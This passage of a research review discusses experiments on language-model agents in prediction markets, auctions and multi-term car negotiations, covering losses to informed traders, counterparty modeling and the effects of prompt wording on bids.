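*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) comes closest to testing informed trading. Three language models traded shares that paid £1 if the answer to a yes-or-no question was yes. Each model had private signals, and the three models' signals together revealed the answer. They traded in turn with an automatic dealer and could see how earlier orders had moved the price.

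The dealer's price followed a formula. A trader who moved the price of the correct outcome from p to q made a profit, in pounds, of

100 × ln(q/p)

For example, raising the price from 0.50 to 0.75 earned about £41, and lowering it from 0.50 to 0.25 lost £69. Across all traders, the effects of intermediate price changes cancel out. The group's total profit or loss therefore depends only on the starting and final prices, so it doesn't show how much money traders took from one another.

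This makes it possible to distinguish losses caused by poor inference from losses to informed rivals. In the first 1,772 markets, played in January 2026 with models ranging from Google's small Gemma 3 to Gemini 3 Flash, the average trader lost £46. Traders who made correct inferences and maximized their profit in each round would have made £25. The three traders in a market together lost £138 on average, all of it to a dealer that had no information about the answer.

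| Trading order | Profit with correct inferences | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| First | £9 | −£58 |
| Second | £14 | −£100 |
| Third | £52 | £20 |

The third trader had the most orders to learn from and was the only one to make money, but it also earned less than it could have. Its advantage over the second trader is statistically clear under only some of the ways Galanis accounts for similarities between markets with the same models.

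A trader can also lose to an informed rival without making a mistake. In one version, the answer was yes only if all three signals were yes. The first two traders saw yes, and the third saw no, so it knew the answer was no. A second trader who reasoned perfectly would raise the price of yes from 0.25 to 0.50 and lose £41, while the third would make £69. Galanis did not run the same market without the decisive signal, so the experiment doesn't show how much an insider adds to the models' losses.

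The models had the most trouble when they had to learn from a price that did not move. In the hardest version, the answer was yes only if exactly two of three signals were yes. All three were yes, and each trader saw two of them. The first two traders should have left the price at 0.50. The third could then have inferred that its unseen signal was yes, because if it had been no, the second trader could have worked out the answer and pushed the price to 1. The third trader should therefore have moved the price to 0, but the typical market ended at 0.50.

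In April 2026 Galanis tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the hardest version of the test, they got close to the right price in 16.7 percent of markets, compared with 18.7 percent for the earlier models. The share of markets with confidently wrong prices fell from 30.3 to 10.4 percent, and the share with prices that stayed near 0.50 rose from 37.6 to 66 percent. The newer models avoided large losses but missed most of the available profit. In the three easier versions, they were right more often than the earlier models.

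Some traders also lose because their rivals are more skilled. In the January markets, each extra point on a capability index was associated with about £14 more profit for a trader, and each extra point in the group's average score was associated with £11 less. Galanis describes *Machine Spirits* (2026), an experiment in which advanced models exploited weaker ones in a simulated asset market.

### What a direct test would measure

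Other trading experiments do not establish why an agent lost money. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays real prediction markets, including their fees. An agent running on the small model GPT-4.1-nano traded heavily and lost money when contracts settled, but informed opponents, fees and bad forecasts could all have contributed. *Prediction Arena* (2026) lets models trade on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where any losses are equally hard to explain. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) includes hostile traders instructed to work out the truth and bet against it. Unlike insiders, these traders lose money when they are right about the truth.

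A direct test would run the same market twice and tell one trader the asset's true value in only one of the runs. The difference in the other traders' profits would measure how much the insider's knowledge cost them. Experimenters could adapt the design of *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), in which ten GPT-5.2 agents with private signals trade with each other.

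If the language model is the dealer, experimenters could vary the share of informed traders and check whether the dealer widens its spread as much as Glosten and Milgrom's model requires. They could also record markouts, which compare the price of each trade with the market price shortly afterward. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses markouts to measure adverse selection. A dealer that sells at $101 just before the price rises to $103 has a markout of −$2. Experimenters would need to count fees separately. Comparing the dealer's results with those of a calculated strategy that has the same information would show how much of the loss was avoidable.

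Such a test also needs many trades. The dealer who sells at $101 either gains $11 or loses $9 on each sale, so its average loss of $2 is easy to mistake for bad luck. The expected loss would reach twice its standard error only after about 90 independent sales.

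## Does telling an agent to reason about its counterparty reduce its losses?

Adding a few lines to an agent's prompt is the simplest way to encourage it to act on what it knows about its counterparty, but the results so far are mixed. Language models can usually describe a counterparty correctly when given the facts, but they often get no better a deal for it. The knowledge helps only if the agent acts on it. A dealer who knows that some customers have inside information, for example, still loses money until it widens its spread. The prompts that improved bidding most either told the agent to check its own bid or gave it the right answer, and researchers tested them only in auctions without a winner's curse.

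### From a belief to a better deal

Suppose the buyer in the acquiring-a-company game is about to bid 60, and a prompt tells it to think about the owner first. To avoid the loss, the buyer has to get through four steps:

- infer what the owner knows and wants: the owner knows the company's value and will refuse any bid below it
- work out what acceptance would reveal: a company that the buyer can get for 60 is worth less than 60 to it on average
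- choose a better action: bid nothing
- hold to it: refuse to bid even if the owner claims that a rival has offered 70

The cursed buyer manages the first step but fails at the second. Experimenters can't tell from the final result of a negotiation which step went wrong, so they also have to record what the agent believed and how it changed its offers.

### A car sale with the other side's priorities in hand

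Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) recorded all of these in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents negotiated ten contract terms for the sale of a car: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. The researchers randomly set how much each agent cared about each term, which left room for trades. If the buyer cares a lot about a luxury interior and the seller doesn't, the seller can offer one in return for a higher price, and both gain.

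An agent's score for a contract is a weighted sum of the terms, rescaled so that 1 is the agent's ideal contract and 0 is the worst one within its limits, which it values the same as no deal. The two sides' limits always overlapped, so some contract was better than no deal for both, and every failed negotiation was an avoidable loss.

In some negotiations, an agent also received a list that ranked the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible. The list did not include exact weights or the lowest score the other side would accept. It came with advice to demand something in return for whatever the other side badly wanted, and to offer just enough to get a deal. The experiment therefore tested the information and the advice together.

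The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving the list to neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B for the main tests and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models from 2025 that write private reasoning before each message.

Another language model read this reasoning and recorded the agent's beliefs about what the other side wanted, such as a lower price. A belief counted as correct if it concerned one of the five terms that mattered most to the other side and had the direction right. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70 percent of informed Qwen3 buyers' beliefs were correct. Informed sellers' accuracy rose more slowly, and uninformed agents were less accurate but still beat chance. Before any offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, and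 cared little about the trade-in or the down payment.

The informed agents had the answers in their prompts, so their accuracy shows that they read the list and took it into account, not that they can work out a stranger's preferences. The table gives the average scores and the share of negotiations that failed.

| Who had the list | Qwen3: buyer | Qwen3: seller | Qwen3: no deal | DeepSeek-R1: buyer | DeepSeek-R1: seller | DeepSeek-R1: no deal |
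|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 with Qwen3 and 0.070 with DeepSeek-R1. Each increase is about three times its standard error. The seller's score fell by 0.044 and 0.016, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Giving the list only to the buyer made little difference to the buyer's score with either model.

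The uninformed buyer had the same instructions whether or not the seller had the list, so a seller that ignored the list would have done as well, on average, as one that never received it. Any drop in the seller's score when it had the list is therefore a loss from error. This experiment is a cleaner test than the trades in cheap goods, where the uninformed agents' prompts also changed between conditions.

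These scores appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as 0 for both sides, the Qwen3 buyer no longer gains anything from the seller's list (0.566 without it and 0.561 with it), and the seller's loss grows to 0.074. With DeepSeek-R1, where negotiations did not fail more often, the buyer still gains 0.069. The extra failures with Qwen3 may be due to chance. Cosentino and colleagues ran the condition without lists twice, and 13 percent of negotiations failed in one run and 5 percent in the other.

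### Concessions with nothing in return

To find out why the sellers did not profit, the researchers calculated two numbers for each new offer:

- concession = the sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms on which the agent had stated a belief about the other side
- own gain = the average of s × Δ over the agent's own top priorities

Here Δ is the change in the agent's offer on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign d is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of the term and −1 if it believes they want less. The sign s is +1 if the agent itself wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

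Suppose a seller mainly wants a high price and a late delivery date, and it cuts its price by 0.1 because it believes the buyer wants to pay less. This is a concession of 0.1. If the seller changes nothing else, its own gain is −0.05. If it also makes the delivery date later by 0.2, it gets something in return for the lower price, and its own gain is +0.05.

When agents made a concession, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. With Qwen3, this gain was lowest for the side that had the list. Sellers tended to offer terms close to what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers held back what they believed the seller wanted. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the list helped accommodating sellers identify what they could give away.

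The final contracts fit this explanation. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a higher price in return. On average, their prices were within $1,000 of those in deals where the buyer had given way. In 123 deals for sedans, the first price named by either side predicted the final price far better than how much either side cared about price did.

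DeepSeek-R1 fit this pattern only in part. Its sellers also made concessions without getting anything in return, but its buyers made concessions too. When those buyers faced an informed seller, they also gained slightly on their own priorities.

The measure of own gain scores each offer separately, so it doesn't account for the other side reciprocating a concession in its next message. It also weights all the top priorities equally, although giving up a lot on the least important of them to gain a little on the most important can be a good trade.

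The general instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told both sides that making a deal was important and that any deal above their minimum was better than none. In the last round, they told agents to accept any such offer. Almost every contract met that standard, so the instructions encouraged agents to settle for little. This may explain why informed agents did not hold out for more, but it doesn't explain why buyers did better than sellers.

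### Requiring a trade in every message

If the sellers failed because they forgot to ask for something in return, requiring them to name a demand should fix the problem. In a second experiment, agents on both sides had to fill in a template before each message, naming a term to concede, a term to demand and the exact exchange.

The template did not make the deals clearly better. The researchers measured each contract's distance from an efficient one, which can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. When both sides had the lists, the template increased this distance from 0.053 to 0.058 with Qwen3 and reduced it from 0.074 to 0.066 with DeepSeek-R1. Failures rose from 13 to 20 percent with Qwen3 and from 11 to 13 percent with DeepSeek-R1. If failures count as 0, the two sides' combined score fell from 1.01 to 0.93 with Qwen3 and hardly changed with DeepSeek-R1.

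The template helps an agent plan a single message but gives no guidance on what to do if the other side refuses. In one conversation, a buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both proposals were sensible trades, but the seller's reversed the increase the buyer had asked for.

The lists did help the two sides find better contracts. With Qwen3 and no template, the distance from an efficient contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053 when both sides had the lists. Knowing the other side's preferences can therefore increase the surplus a little, even when it doesn't get an agent a larger share.

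### Modeling the opponent before every message

An agent without such a list has to guess. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built this guess into the standard agent for AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 negotiations over goods, taxi rides, food deliveries and apartments. Before each message, the agent privately estimates the opponent's reservation price, rates its confidence from 0 to 100, describes the opponent's tactic and plans its own. The researchers leave these notes out of the conversation history, so the agent makes a new estimate each round.

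One model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, was tested without the step. Its score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in the 40 negotiations with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in the 120 with several buyers or sellers. Over the whole benchmark, it fell from 25.1 to 20.0. The model's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.7 between repeated runs, so the overall fall is probably real. The fall in one-to-one negotiations could be chance.

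The score measures how good a deal is for both sides together. If the buyer gets a fraction r_b of the largest possible surplus, the seller gets r_s and they agree in round t, the score is

0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 320 × r_b × r_s)

An immediate deal that creates the full surplus and splits it equally scores 100, and one that gives everything to one side scores 20. A negotiation without a valid deal scores about −2.6. Both sides used the notes, so a higher score doesn't mean an agent lost less to its opponent. Testing that would require giving the notes to only one side.

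The notes also include a plan, so the benefit may come from planning rather than modeling the opponent. Liu and colleagues do not report how accurate the estimated reservation prices were in this test.

The notes did not prevent serious mistakes either. Judging from the published averages, about a third of Qwen3-VL-32B's negotiations ended without a valid deal, although only 5.7 percent ran out of time. Most of the other failures were probably contracts that left one side worse off than no deal, which a simple profit check could have blocked.

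Simulating the opponent added little to the benefit of the notes. On 32 of the tasks, the model scored 20.3 without the notes, 24.5 with them, and 25.9 when it also tested several possible moves against a simulated opponent. The last gain, 1.4 points, could easily be chance on so few tasks. The researchers add that testing moves this way can only be as good as the model's guesses about what the opponent wants.

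### Prompts that changed how models bid

The largest gains from prompting come from auctions. In the 2025 version of their study, Shah and colleagues added six different texts to the rules of a second-price auction and had GPT-4 models bid for 15 rounds. These were private-value auctions, so the best bid is the bidder's own value and the winner's curse does not arise.

The table shows how well the bids matched the bidders' values. The fit, R², is 1 for perfect bids and falls as the errors grow relative to the spread of the data. The last column shows the total squared error relative to that of the unchanged prompt, assuming every version had the same number of bids.

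| Text added to the rules | Fit (R²) | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | – |
| The rules as a menu of possible outcomes | 0.53 | −20% |
| The rules as a clock with a rising price | 0.30 | 0% |
| Questions about what would happen with a higher or lower bid | 0.84 | −70% |
| Correct advice to bid one's value | 0.95 | −90% |
| Wrong advice to bid half one's value | −0.83 | +65% |
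| Encouragement to be neutral about risk | 0.40 | +5% |

The questions about higher and lower bids are the best evidence that a way of thinking can help, because they don't give the bidder the answer. But they are about the bidder's own options, not its rivals' knowledge or motives.

Thinking about rivals may even have hurt some bidders. In the 15-round auctions, some deliberately bid above their value to seem unpredictable or to learn how their rivals played. Such bids almost disappeared when the researchers held a single round and told bidders to maximize their expected profit. The researchers made both changes at once, so either could explain the drop.

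Both kinds of advice worked mainly because the models followed them. When given the wrong advice, many models bid half their value. Some raised their bids in later rounds but did not reach the best strategy. How well such advice works depends on how well its author understands the auction. A simple rule is harder to write when the item is worth the same to every bidder, because the right correction to a bid depends on how noisy the bidders' estimates are and how many rivals there are.

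Restating the amounts in four other currencies and translating the rules into Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Hindi made little difference. The one clear exception was the Russian version of the first-price auction, where models bid almost their full value and left themselves little profit. Removing the instructions to plan and reflect had a larger effect. Without them, models bid about the same in first-price and second-price auctions, although the best bids differ.

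### The clock description helped some models and hurt another

The 2026 version of the study, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, again uses the idea of a price clock. The auction is still a sealed-bid, second-price auction with private values, but the new instructions describe a bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out as the price rises. People bid closer to their true values when experimenters describe the auction this way.

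| Model | Average deviation, standard text | Average deviation, clock text | Bids within 2% of value, standard text | Bids within 2% of value, clock text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% | 37% |

In an additional test, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B improved from 26.3 to 13.5 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is doubtful, because far fewer of its bids were almost exactly right. It stopped overbidding and began to bid slightly too low.

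Shah and colleagues say Gemini had little room to improve because it already bid close to its values. That would explain an unchanged error, but not one that nearly doubled. The clock text halved GPT-4o's average deviation in 2026, but it left the total error unchanged in the 2025 version. The two tests used different models and numbers of rounds, so a prompt that worked in one setting may not work in another.

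These results are even weaker evidence about common-value auctions, where bidders tend to make the opposite mistake and pay too much. In the 2025 test without added text, bids below value accounted for 92 percent of the squared error, and those bidders missed profitable purchases. A prompt that encourages higher bids would help them but hurt bidders in common-value auctions, and a warning that winners tend to overpay would do the reverse.

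### Do warnings work?

No published experiment appears to have compared language-model bidders' profits in a common-value auction with and without a warning about the winner's curse. The same is true of warnings about adverse selection in the acquiring-a-company game. Experiments in bargaining and simulated markets have tested warnings, with mixed results.

Takenami and colleagues warned GPT-4o about extreme opening prices, but this helped it little. Most agents in Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* still did badly when given defensive advice. Karten and colleagues helped their used-car buyers much more with a prompt about checking sellers' claims.

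Specific prompts may have done better because they identified what to check. The car buyers' prompt listed evidence such as the seller's rating, and the useful questions in the private-value auctions specified what to compare. An agent told only to be careful has to work that out itself. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the results. A direct test would give the same model each kind of prompt in the same market.

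A test of such a warning would also have to count the good deals that a warned agent refuses. In the lemons example, suppose that cars advertised as good sell for $8,000. If a quarter of lemon owners lie, such a car is worth $8,600 on average, so a buyer who distrusts every claim and refuses to buy gives up $600 per car. If 60 percent of them lie, the car is worth $7,375 on average, and refusing saves the buyer $625. The buyers Galat and Rizoiu studied were already too suspicious in games where the average product was worth its price, so a general warning would probably have cost them money.

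The company game allows a similar test of whether an agent understands a warning about adverse selection. When values range from 0 to 100, the best bid is always 0, so bidding 0 could reflect either understanding or general caution. When values range from 50 to 100, as in one of Holt and Sherman's designs, an agent that understands the warning should still bid 100. That is the best bid because it always succeeds and earns an average of 12.5 points, which the agent forgoes if the warning makes it too cautious to bid.
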